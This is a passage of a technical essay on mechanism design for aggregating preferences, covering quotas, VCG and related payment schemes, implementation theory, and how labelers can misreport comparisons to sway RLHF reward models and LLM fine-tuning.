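| 2 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 5/8 |
| −1 | 3/8 |
| −2 | 1/8 |

Suppose a person truly values yes at 2 on one decision and at 1 on another. Announcing these values honestly gives an expected value of 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375. Without a quota, the person would announce 2 on both and expect 2.625. A quota that allows only one 2 and one 1 lets the person report only which decision they care about more. The only possible lie is then to swap the two values, which lowers the expected value to 2.125.

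In this example, fully honest reports would raise the total value of the decisions by about 6% over ordinary voting. If strong preferences were ten times as strong as weak ones instead of twice as strong, the gain would be about 14%.

The quota forces some lies. With four decisions, each person must announce each of the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 exactly once, but people's true values fit this rule only about 9% of the time. Someone whose true values are 2, 2, 1 and −1 must misreport at least one. The report with the fewest lies would announce −2 on a decision where the person strongly wants yes. The person does better by announcing 2, 1, −1 and −2 in that order, although three of these are false, because this puts the highest values on the decisions where the person most wants yes.

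This distinction caused an error in the original paper. Jackson and Sonnenschein defined approximate honesty as telling as few lies as possible, but their proof showed only that people needn't shuffle their true values among decisions. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected the definition by allowing more lies and confirmed that the fraction of false announcements still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

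That fraction shrinks fairly slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ decisions. In the example, the quota makes at least 32% of announcements false on average when there are four decisions, 7% when there are a hundred, and 0.7% when there are ten thousand. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* gives a more refined procedure for two-person bargaining, with losses that shrink exponentially.

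### What a quota assumes

A quota normalizes announcements across decisions. In the example, everyone's announcements have the same range, from −2 to 2, and the same variance, 2.5. The quota fixes the entire distribution, which is stricter than fixing one statistic. Under variance normalization, a well-informed liar could shrink the differences between many options and put all the spread on one contest, whereas the quota stops anyone from announcing more than 2 on any decision.

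Like other normalizations, a quota gives equal influence to people with unequal stakes. A person for whom every decision is trivial gets as many strong claims as someone whose livelihood depends on half of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism therefore doesn't require comparing stakes between people, but a designer who thinks one person has more at stake would have to give that person a larger quota.

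The designer also has to know how often people have strong preferences. If people feel strongly about only a tenth of the decisions but the quota requires them to announce strong preferences on half, at least four out of five of those announcements will be false. The designer can't learn this frequency from past decisions under ordinary voting, because the votes record which side people took but not how much they cared.

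The argument for honesty also depends on people being unable to predict one another's announcements. Suppose the person in the example learns that the other will announce 1 on the decision worth 2, and −1 on the decision worth 1. If the person honestly announces 2 and 1, they win the first decision by more than they need and tie on the second, which goes to a coin toss, so their expected value is 2.5. If they swap the two announcements, they win both decisions and get 3. On a real service, people often know which proposals are popular, so they can save their strong claims for the close ones.

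Each person's preferences must also be independent from one decision to the next. If twenty consecutive decisions concern privacy, someone who cares deeply about privacy will run out of strong claims, while others will have to use theirs on questions that mean little to them. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the method can work over time, but impatience reduces the number of decisions that effectively count. Also, a person who has used up one type of claim can't make it again, even in an emergency.

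With more than two people, groups might coordinate their announcements. Jackson and Sonnenschein have the system check whether some people's announcements depend on someone else's more than chance would explain, and replace suspicious ones with random draws. The most that any coalition can gain then approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. But the check assumes that people's true preferences are independent. If two users really do have similar tastes, the system may flag the similarity as collusion and discard honest reports.

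People must also take part in all the decisions or none. If they could withdraw from individual decisions after seeing the results, some could gain by lying about their preferences in some decisions and withdrawing from the ones that went badly.

If these conditions hold, the guarantee is unusually strong for a rule that isn't strategyproof. A person who reports as honestly as the quota allows gets close to the intended average value no matter what the others do. In every equilibrium, everyone's average approaches that value.

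### Large groups

A large group can also weaken the incentive to lie, because one person's report hardly changes the terms others face. Many rules set prices or something similar, such as the cut-off for getting a place in a popular course. If honesty is the best policy for someone who treats these numbers as fixed, it becomes nearly optimal as the group grows. Azevedo and Budish call this property strategyproofness in the large.

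An equal-budget market for computing time and storage meets the condition. At given prices, a person's menu is every bundle the budget can buy, and reporting honestly gets them the bundle they like most. A person could gain by misreporting to shift the prices, but with thousands of participants the effect is tiny.

Other rules reward misreporting however many people take part. Suppose a system assigns users to time slots, starting by giving everyone the slot they rank first and drawing lots where too many people want the same one. A user with S1's preferences has an even chance of getting slot A. Slot B has just enough room for those who rank it first, so anyone who loses the draw for A ends up in C. Ranking A first is worth 0.5 to this user, while ranking B first secures 0.6. Adding a million users and a matching number of places doesn't change this comparison. If the system instead went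 through users in random order and gave each the remaining slot they ranked highest, honesty would be best in a group of any size, because an honest ranking would get each user their favourite of the slots left.

Range normalization has a similar problem when a system uses it to divide goods. Suppose each of many users can get up to one hour of computing time, and the system gives each user more time until their reported utility is rising at only 1.25 per hour. A user with utility $\sqrt{x}$ who reports it honestly gets 0.16 hours. But the user can instead report a utility that rises at a constant rate just above 1.25 per hour, reaches 1 just before 0.8 hours, and then stays flat. This report is concave and runs from 0 to 1, so the system accepts it and assigns the user nearly 0.8 hours. One user's report doesn't noticeably affect the cut-off of 1.25, so the lie works just as well in a group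 of a million.

When the group chooses a single option, range voting does meet the formal condition, but only because the gain from voting at all, honestly or not, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. S1's 5% relative advantage from exaggerating is the same with a thousand voters or a million, so anyone who bothers to vote strategically still has a reason to exaggerate. A designer who relies on the size of the group has to hope that people are honest when little is at stake.

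*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the incentive to lie without using utilities. It counts how many extra copies of a person's honest vote would achieve at least as much for them as their best lie. For example, under the Borda count, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. In the running example, the honest totals are 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. If S1 ranks B last, all three options tie on 3, and A wins if ties are broken alphabetically. Adding one copy of S1's honest vote instead would bring A and B level on 5, and A would again win the tie-break. The lie is therefore worth one extra vote.

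In general, a lie under the Borda count is worth at most $m-2$ honest votes when there are $m$ options, no matter how many people vote. When each person names one option and the most popular wins, a lie can be worth as many honest votes as about half the electorate. A lie can be worth even more under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. In an example with 101 voters and four options, one lie changes the winner from the voter's last choice to their third. Two additional honest votes would do the same under the Borda count, but instant runoff needs at least 24 and may need 100, depending on how it breaks ties.

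Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats voters alike and lets every option win under some reports, it cannot guarantee less than $m-2$ for every group size. This favours the Borda count for a large group with few options. With a hundred candidate responses from a language model, however, $m-2$ is 98, and a small panel would do better by having each member name one response. These worst-case figures don't measure how often someone could use such a lie.

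| Safeguard | Condition | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on one scale | Single-peaked preferences | Ignores strength of preference | People rank a middle position last |
| Voting issue by issue | Separable preferences; every combination is possible | Ignores strength of preference; can leave everyone worse off | People want to know how one vote went before casting the next |
| Quota across decisions | Many similar, independent decisions; known distribution of preferences | Forces some false reports; leaves no extra say in an emergency | People save strong claims for close decisions or run out early |
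| Choice from an equal-budget menu | Large group in which nobody can move the prices | Gives people with greater needs no more than others | A few large users or an organized group shift the prices |
| Borda count | Many more voters than options | Uses only rankings; some lies still succeed | People rank a popular rival last |

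## Choosing safeguards that use payments or mutual knowledge

Most safeguards without payments ignore how strongly people feel, because anyone can claim a strong preference for free. A system that charges people for the effects of their reports can take claims of strong preference into account. If the stakeholders know one another's preferences, the system can also use what they report about each other.

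### Charging people for the losses they cause

The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. The system picks the option $x^*$ with the highest total of reported utilities $r_j$. Each person then pays the difference between what the others could have had without that person and what they get now:

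$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(x^*)$$

Suppose the utilities in the running example are amounts of money, so that S1 would pay up to 0.4 to have A instead of B. If everyone reports honestly, B wins, and the payments are:

| | Others' best total without this person | Others' total under B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7 (B) | 1.7 | 0 |
| S2 | 1.8 (A) | 1.6 | 0.2 |
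| S3 | 1.3 (B) | 1.3 | 0 |

S2's presence changes the winner from A to B. S1 loses 0.4 and S3 gains 0.2 from the change, so S2 pays their net loss of 0.2.

If S1 falsely reports (1, 0, 0), A wins, but the others' total falls from 1.7 to 0.8. S1 pays that 0.9 difference for a policy worth 1 to it and keeps 0.1, compared with 0.6 for an honest report. Inflating the whole row to (10, 6, 0) has the same result, so the system doesn't need to normalize reports.

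In effect, VCG puts prices on each person's menu. S1 can have B for nothing, C for 0.7 or A for 0.9, and S1's report has no influence on these prices. Honesty always selects the best item, because a person's utility after payment is

$$u_i(x^*) + \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(x^*) \;-\; \max_x \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(x)$$

Person $i$ can't affect the last term by changing their report. The first two terms add up to the total that the system maximizes if person $i$ reports honestly.

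The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to VCG because it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. Under VCG, an outcome includes a payment, and everyone prefers to pay less. VCG also assumes that an option's monetary value to someone doesn't depend on how much they have to pay.

### Where VCG falls short

The 0.2 that S2 pays has to leave the group. If the system divided it equally among the three stakeholders, S3 could report 1 for A instead of 0.8. B would still win, but S2's payment would double to 0.4, and so would S3's share of it. In general, no payment rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the highest total and balance the budget.

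Groups can cheat too. Suppose S1 and S3 agree to report that A is worth 10 and every other option is worth nothing. A wins, and neither pays, because A would still have won if only one of them had taken part. S1 gains 0.4 and S3 loses 0.2, so if S1 gives S3 0.3, both are better off. S2, who had 0.5 after paying, ends up with nothing. One person with two accounts can do the same.

VCG also gives more weight to rich people's preferences. If S1 is so rich that money matters a tenth as much to it as to the others, (10, 6, 0) may be its honest report. A then wins, and S1 pays 0.9 for a change that is worth 4 to it. VCG maximizes total willingness to pay, which equals social welfare only if a unit of money matters equally to everyone.

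### Balancing the budget with expected payments

The expected-externality mechanism, designed by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, keeps the money within the group but offers a weaker guarantee. Each person receives a payment equal to the average benefit that their report brings to the others. The system calculates this average from the probabilities of the others' preferences, and the others fund the payment in equal shares. A person's own report doesn't affect what they contribute, so sharing the cost gives nobody a reason to lie.

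Take a single decision from the earlier example of linked decisions, in which each of two people valued yes over no at −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a coin toss settled ties. If one person announces 2, the answer is yes unless the other's value is −2, when a coin decides. The other's average benefit is therefore

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12(-2) - 1 + 1 + 2\right) = 0.25$$

It is also 0.25 for an announcement of −2, and 0.625 for 1 or −1. So a person who announces a strong value pays 0.375 to one who announces a weak value, and neither pays if both announce strong values or both announce weak ones.

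At this price of 0.375, announcing 2 instead of 1 is worthwhile only for someone whose true value is 2. It raises the chance of yes from 5/8 to 7/8, an increase worth 0.5 to that person but only 0.25 to someone whose true value is 1.

The guarantee is only Bayesian, so honesty may no longer be the best choice for someone who learns what the other person will announce. If a person whose value is 1 learns that the other will announce −1, announcing 1 leads to a coin toss worth 0.5, while announcing 2 secures a yes worth 0.625 after the payment. People may also refuse to take part. Someone whose value is −1 expects to end up with −0.19, and would rather stay out if staying out kept the answer at no.

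### Making every equilibrium a good one

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, other equilibria may exist. If S1 and S3 both report that A is worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing, neither can gain by changing only their own report. They could therefore end up with A without an agreement.

Implementation theory deals with this problem by seeking rules under which every equilibrium leads to the outcome the designer wants, even if people's messages aren't literally true. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) calls this full implementation and contrasts it with partial implementation, which requires a desirable outcome in at least one equilibrium. Much of the theory assumes that the stakeholders know one another's preferences, even though the designer doesn't.

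Any rule that can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium must satisfy Maskin monotonicity, a condition Eric Maskin found in a paper that circulated in 1977 and appeared in a journal in 1999. Suppose the rule chooses an option $x$, and people's preferences then change, but nobody comes to prefer anything to $x$ that they didn't already prefer to it. Under Maskin monotonicity, the rule must still choose $x$.

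*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains why the condition is necessary. Before the change, some set of messages led to $x$ in equilibrium, so nobody could get an outcome they liked better by deviating. After the change they still can't, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and still lead to $x$. If the rule now selected a different outcome, this equilibrium would lead to the wrong one.

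Adding range-normalized utilities violates the condition when the outcomes are the three policies themselves. In the running example, B wins with 2.3. If S1's value for B falls from 0.6 to 0.05, B's total drops to 1.75 and A wins with 1.8. But S1 still ranks A first, B second and C last, so B hasn't dropped in S1's ranking. No game that ends in one of the three policies for certain can choose B in the first case and A in the second, because S1 would behave the same way in both.

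A coin toss between A and C can reveal the difference, because at 0.6 S1 prefers B to the coin toss, and at 0.05 S1 prefers the coin toss. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls a person whose preference reverses in this way a "whistle-blower" and the alternative that reveals the reversal a "test allocation".

Maskin also showed how to use a whistle-blower when there are at least three people. Everyone reports everyone's preferences. If all the reports agree, the system applies the rule. If one person disagrees, they can get a different outcome, but only one that they wouldn't prefer according to the others' reports. Suppose S1 values B at 0.05 but everybody reports 0.6. S1 can object and ask for the coin toss instead, and the system grants it because someone who valued B at 0.6 would be worse off with the toss. S1's utility rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so the false consensus isn't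 an equilibrium. If 0.6 were true, the same objection would lower S1's utility by 0.1.

Besides monotonicity, Maskin's proof assumes "no veto power", which means that the rule chooses any option that everyone except perhaps one person likes best. It also needs a way to resolve wider disagreements. In the standard version, everyone names a whole number, and whoever names the largest gets what they want. This eliminates bad equilibria because someone can always name a larger number, but it is impractical for a real service.

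Even coin tosses can't make range totals monotonic in every case. If S1 valued B at 0.2, B would beat A by 1.9 to 1.8. If S3's value for A then rose from 0.8 to 0.95, A would win with 1.95. But B is S3's favourite both before and after the rise, so S3 would choose B over any lottery, and offering one could not reveal the change.

Two-party systems are even harder to safeguard. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) recounts very general theorems that rule out Nash implementation of Pareto-optimal rules for two people. These theorems exclude every bargaining solution that is both Pareto-optimal and symmetric, including the Nash bargaining solution. Nash implementation therefore can't guarantee that solution's outcome, even between two AI agents that know everything about each other.

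### Challenges and small fines

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that a designer can implement many more rules by having people act in turn and by fining them. Suppose S2 knows that S1 values B at 0.6. A simple game for the running example has four steps:

1. S1 announces its value for B, either 0.6 or 0.05.
2. S2 may challenge the announcement. If S2 doesn't, the system chooses the policy with the highest total.
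3. If S2 does challenge, S1 pays a fine of 1 and chooses between B and a coin toss between A and C.
4. If S1's choice contradicts its announcement, S2 receives the fine. Otherwise S2 pays a fine of 1 as well.

If S1 falsely announces 0.05, S2 challenges. S1 has already paid the fine, so it chooses the option it prefers, B. This exposes the lie, and S1 ends up with 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. S1 can foresee this, so it announces 0.6. S2 doesn't challenge an honest announcement, because S1 would still choose B and S2 would lose 1.

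Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima instead allow a small chance of the wrong outcome. In a simplified version, the system sets aside 1% of the probability for lotteries that give people a reason to describe their preferences honestly at the start. It divides the other 99% into a thousand slices and collects separate reports for each. The first person to depart from the opening descriptions pays a fine of 0.01. Lying in one slice changes a person's expected utility by at most about 0.001, so nobody wants to be the first to lie.

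Both methods depend on what people know about and expect of each other. In Moore and Repullo's game, suppose S2's information about S1 is right 99% of the time. If S2 expects S1 to be honest and S1 reports 0.05, S2 will naturally conclude that its own information was wrong this time. With these fines, S2 stays silent if it thinks there is more than a 77% chance that S1 is telling the truth. S1 can then lie safely, so S2 was wrong to expect honesty. In 2012, Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proved more generally that when a sequential game implements a rule that isn't monotonic, arbitrarily small doubts about people's preferences can create an equilibrium with a bad outcome.

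Abreu and Matsushima's method requires people to reason through up to a thousand steps about what the others will do. The members of a small team might know each other well enough for one of these games, and software agents might manage reasoning that long. The users of a public chatbot know almost nothing about one another, so safeguards that rely on mutual knowledge can't protect it.

### Payments for fine-tuning a shared model

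Payments need no such knowledge, and several groups of researchers have adapted them to language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as the departments of a company, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group $i$ reports its size $w_i$ and a reward model, which is a function that scores every possible response between 0 and 1. The provider looks for the model $\theta$ that maximizes

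$$W(\theta) = \sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score that group $i$'s reward model gives to the model's responses, and $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\theta_0$. The payment is VCG with the penalty included. If $W_{-i}$ is the same objective without group $i$'s own term, $\theta_{-i}$ the model that maximizes it, and $\theta^*$ the model that the provider chooses, group $i$ pays

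$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

Honesty about both scores and size is then a dominant strategy. Without payments, honesty usually isn't the best strategy. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group gives different scores to different responses and gives none of them a 0, it can gain by lying whatever the others report, for instance by lowering the score of the response it likes least. Range normalization prevents this exaggeration by forcing everyone's worst option to 0. For groups that already give some response a 0, Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is still not optimal under further conditions, which they argue are very likely to hold.

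The provider will never measure preferences exactly, but Sun and colleagues show that if every score is off by at most $\varepsilon$, group $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. For a group of five people and errors of up to 0.01, that is 0.1, out of a possible value of 5. The payment rule works only for objectives that are sums, so it doesn't cover the product of utilities that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes, or rules that maximize the utility of the worst-off group.

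In their experiments, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B separately for different goals, such as harmlessness and humour, and mixed the results to get a list of candidate models. They then simulated groups that inflated their size or exaggerated how much they disagreed with the others. They also simulated three groups of 4, 5 and 3 people, who cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively, using scores from earlier research. The first group's results depended on the size it claimed:

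| Claimed size | Value to the group | Payment | Value after payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without payments, the group could have more than tripled its value by doubling its claimed size, and the total would have fallen by a third. Although no people took part, these results are good evidence that crude lies can benefit the liar and do damage overall. They are weaker evidence about the payments themselves, because the provider picked the best model from a short list, and in that case honesty is already mathematically guaranteed to be the best strategy.

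Calculating the payments exactly requires one extra training run per group, to find out how well the other groups could have done without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with checkpoints saved during training. This requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honest reporting, because a group's report influences the checkpoints. Alternatively, the provider can stop the extra training runs early, which preserves the incentive to report honestly but may leave the provider owing a group money.

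People find it easier to compare two options than to write down a utility function. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each person's costs from pairwise comparisons and calculates VCG payments from the estimates. The paper applies this method to paying households to shift their electricity use. With high probability, the most that anyone can gain by answering dishonestly shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. The result assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that honest answers follow a standard model of noisy choice. Labelers' judgments of chatbot responses may not fit these assumptions.

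### An auction for influence over an answer

VCG works only if the system finds the option with the highest total. Suppose its search stops at A in the running example, even though B has a higher total. S2 gets nothing from A, but would get 0.5 from B after paying 0.2. If a false report would lead the search to B, S2 gains by sending it.

A language model can produce too many replies for anyone to find the best one with certainty. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) introduces an auction called MOSAIC that doesn't need to find it. A user asks a question, and advertisers pay to influence the reply. The system generates candidate replies, each advertiser reports how much it values each one, and the system draws one at random. A reply is more likely to be drawn if its total reported value is higher or if an ordinary reference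 model would be more likely to give it. A smaller value of the parameter $\tau$ gives the advertisers' reported values more influence.

Let $\pi_{-i}(y)$ be the probability of reply $y$ if advertiser $i$ stayed out. MOSAIC sets the payment so that an honest advertiser's expected utility is

$$U_i = \tau \ln \sum_y \pi_{-i}(y)\, e^{u_i(y)/\tau}$$

For example, if the three policies are candidate replies to which the reference model assigns equal probability, and $\tau = 1$, then honest reports give probabilities of 32% for A, 53% for B and 15% for C. S1 expects a value of 0.64 and pays 0.05. If S1 instead reports (1, 0, 0), A's probability rises to 42%. S1's expected value rises only to 0.66, but its payment rises to 0.11, so S1 does worse.

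The guarantee holds for any set of candidates, even a few poor ones. More candidates bring the result closer to the ideal distribution. Soumalias and colleagues tested the auction with Llama-2 7B on 50 questions, with two advertisers each. When the model generated candidates with information about the advertisers, four candidates gave a better result than 20 generated without it.

MOSAIC can't guarantee that every advertiser gains by taking part. An advertiser that likes every candidate reply at least as much as an ordinary one can't lose on average, but one that dislikes some of the candidates may. For alignment, it matters more that users don't report their preferences. Their interests enter only through the reference model and the choice of $\tau$, so the auction gets advertisers to be honest about what they want but doesn't ensure that the answer is good for the person who asked.

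### Paying with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replace money with influence over later decisions. Each labeler states a probability that one response is better than another, and the system averages these using weights. After it observes which response turned out to be better, it multiplies each labeler's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{average squared error})$$

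where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. A labeler who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $r$ expects a squared error of $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $r = q$. For example, someone who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 by saying so and 0.4 by claiming certainty.

A penalty that rises in steps can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a scheme that gives a weight of 1 for errors up to 0.2, 0.5 for errors up to 0.5, and 0 for larger errors. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly but 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more.

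Under the squared-error rule, the system's average error approaches that of the best single labeler. After $T$ rounds with $N$ labelers, the gap is at most $3\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. For five labelers, this bound is 0.27 after a hundred rounds and 0.027 after ten thousand.

These results require an observable right answer. The 2024 paper takes it from customers' experience with the model. The 2026 paper covers only prompts whose answers the system can check later, such as whether a road is congested, which sensors in the road can measure. When S1 and S2 disagree about policy A, no sensor can show which is right. If the system used the majority opinion among customers as the answer, a labeler with a minority view would keep more weight by predicting that opinion than by reporting their own preference.

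Hao and Duan also assume that labelers want as much weight as possible. A labeler who cares about one particular question might lie about it and accept less influence afterwards.

### Are payments practical?

Hao and Duan avoid payments because billing would be complicated, and their later paper adds that settling payments for every query would be costly. More seriously, people may refuse to put a price on a moral conviction. A hired labeler may also never use the model, so the value of its behaviour to that labeler is not a sound basis for a charge.

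The billing objection is weakest for organizations. Hospitals or departments that share a model, as in Sun and colleagues' setting, have to divide its cost anyway. VCG payments usually won't add up to that cost, but the provider can also charge each group a fee that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Such a fee doesn't change the incentive to be honest, though some groups may leave if it is high.

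To keep wealth from mattering, a system can give everyone the same number of credits and charge in those instead of money, as some forms of quadratic voting do. The charges work only if people have a reason to save their credits. For example, a company could let its departments spend leftover credits on computing time.

Payments in money or credits may be unacceptable for ethical questions that affect the general public. Designers then have to do without them, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does, and accept lower welfare in exchange for honest reports.

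## Checking a model trained on human feedback

A developer who trains a language model on feedback from many people can end up with a rule for aggregating their preferences without having chosen one. An auditor has to work out which rule the training implements, and then whether labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences under it.

### The rule inside the reward model

In standard RLHF, the developer fits a reward model $\hat u$ to the labelers' comparisons. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

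$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \sigma\bigl(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50%. The chance that they will prefer the higher-scoring response is 73% if the scores differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. The fit doesn't use information about who gave which answer, so a single set of scores has to account for everyone's answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

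Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the responses by Borda count, which is the average win rate apart from scale. Suppose labelers compare every pair equally often and the fit can give each response any score. If a response wins more often than the scores predict, raising its score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A response with a higher score is predicted to do better against every other response, so its average win rate is also higher.

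The Borda totals in the running example are 4 for B, 3 for A and 2 for C, which give fitted scores of 0.47, 0 and −0.47. The scores would be the same if S1 valued B at 0.05 instead of 0.6, because S1's ranking would not change.

Pooled RLHF therefore normalizes each labeler's utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces a labeler's utility for each option with its percentile among that labeler's utilities for all the options, then averages these percentiles across labelers. Labelers who always pick the response they prefer can't gain influence by claiming to care more about everything, but the percentiles also don't reflect how much they actually care.

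Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot would learn to omit it.

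Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. The ranking a model learns from those comparisons does match the ranking by average utility if people's disagreements behave like random noise with the same distribution for every option.

### How a false comparison pays

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers have the same incentive to misreport as voters under the Borda count. Suppose three labelers value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while two others value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. If everyone answers honestly, A wins six of its ten comparisons, B wins seven and C wins two. B gets the highest score, even though three of the five labelers prefer A. A also has a higher total utility than B, 3 compared with 2.3.

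If one of the three falsely claims to prefer C to B, B drops to six wins and ties with A. If the trained model then gives A and B equally often, that labeler's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.55. If a second labeler tells the same lie, A wins outright.

These lies happen to raise total utility, but burying can also backfire. If S1 and S3 bury each other's favourites in the running example, C wins, as it does under variance normalization.

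A reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores, instead of a single score, can help an auditor find the responses on which labelers' answers conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both.

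Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each response by the low end of its score distribution reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But this method can't separate liars from an honest minority, because both widen the distribution in the same way.

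### One labeler against the rest

Some newer methods fit a separate reward function for each labeler and then combine the functions openly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that labelers can still gain by lying. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length or its politeness. In its simplest example, the system chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$, for two labelers:

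| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Reported total | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, a method that maximizes the total chooses $a$. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the method chooses $b$. Labeler 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

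Labelers can't type in their weights, so labeler 1 has to tell this lie through comparisons. When two responses differ only by 1 unit of the second feature, an honest labeler 1 would choose at random. To imitate someone with weights (1, −1), labeler 1 has to pick the response with less of that feature 73% of the time.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Action $a$ gives both labelers a utility of 1/2, while $b$ gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so the method chooses $a$. If labeler 1 claims that $a$ is worth nothing, the method chooses $b$.

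One labeler can do far more damage by claiming to care about a feature nobody cares about. Suppose there are eleven labelers and three features. Action $a$ has almost 1 unit of the first feature and none of the other two, while action $b$ has 0.01 units of the second and almost 1 unit of the third. Ten labelers care only about the first feature, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. The true total value across all labelers is therefore about 1 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$.

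If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, the reported total for $b$ can narrowly exceed the total for $a$. The liar gains 0.01, and the group loses 99% of its welfare. If $b$ has even less of the second feature, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

The liar's influence in this example depends on how the method scales reports. Everyone can claim a weight of up to 1, but each of the ten honest labelers uses only a tenth of that. In a Bradley–Terry model, people with weaker preferences choose less consistently, so each honest labeler picks $a$ over $b$ only about 52% of the time, while the liar picks $b$ 73% of the time. If the system rescaled every report to run from 0 to 1, $a$ would win by ten to one. An auditor who finds that one labeler has this much power should first check whether the method treats consistent answers as strong preferences.

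### Why strategyproofness can cost a factor of k

The same paper proves that in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare with $k$ labelers. If the method makes no use of chance, the argument turns it into a voting rule:

1. Take any set of rankings and create one action for each option, with a separate feature for each action. Give every labeler a reward of 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost 0 for everything else.
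2. Let the voting rule choose whatever the RLHF method would choose for these labelers. Because the method is strategyproof, so is the rule.
3. Suppose that at most two options can ever win. If everyone has the same two favourites and neither can win, the group gets almost nothing.
4. If three or more options can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem makes the rule a dictatorship. Let the dictator rank A first and B second, and let everyone else rank B first and A last. The dictator gets A, for a total of about 1, while B would have given almost $k$.

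With a hundred labelers, the method can therefore lose 99% of the attainable welfare. The paper extends the bound to methods that use chance by considering labelers who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. Random dictatorship loses welfare in the same kind of conflict.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better, the paper restricts what the system can choose. Its method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.)

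1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that is large enough to contain the labeler's reported weights with high probability.
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median of the labelers' weights on each feature separately. Do this for every possible choice of points to get a set of possible medians.
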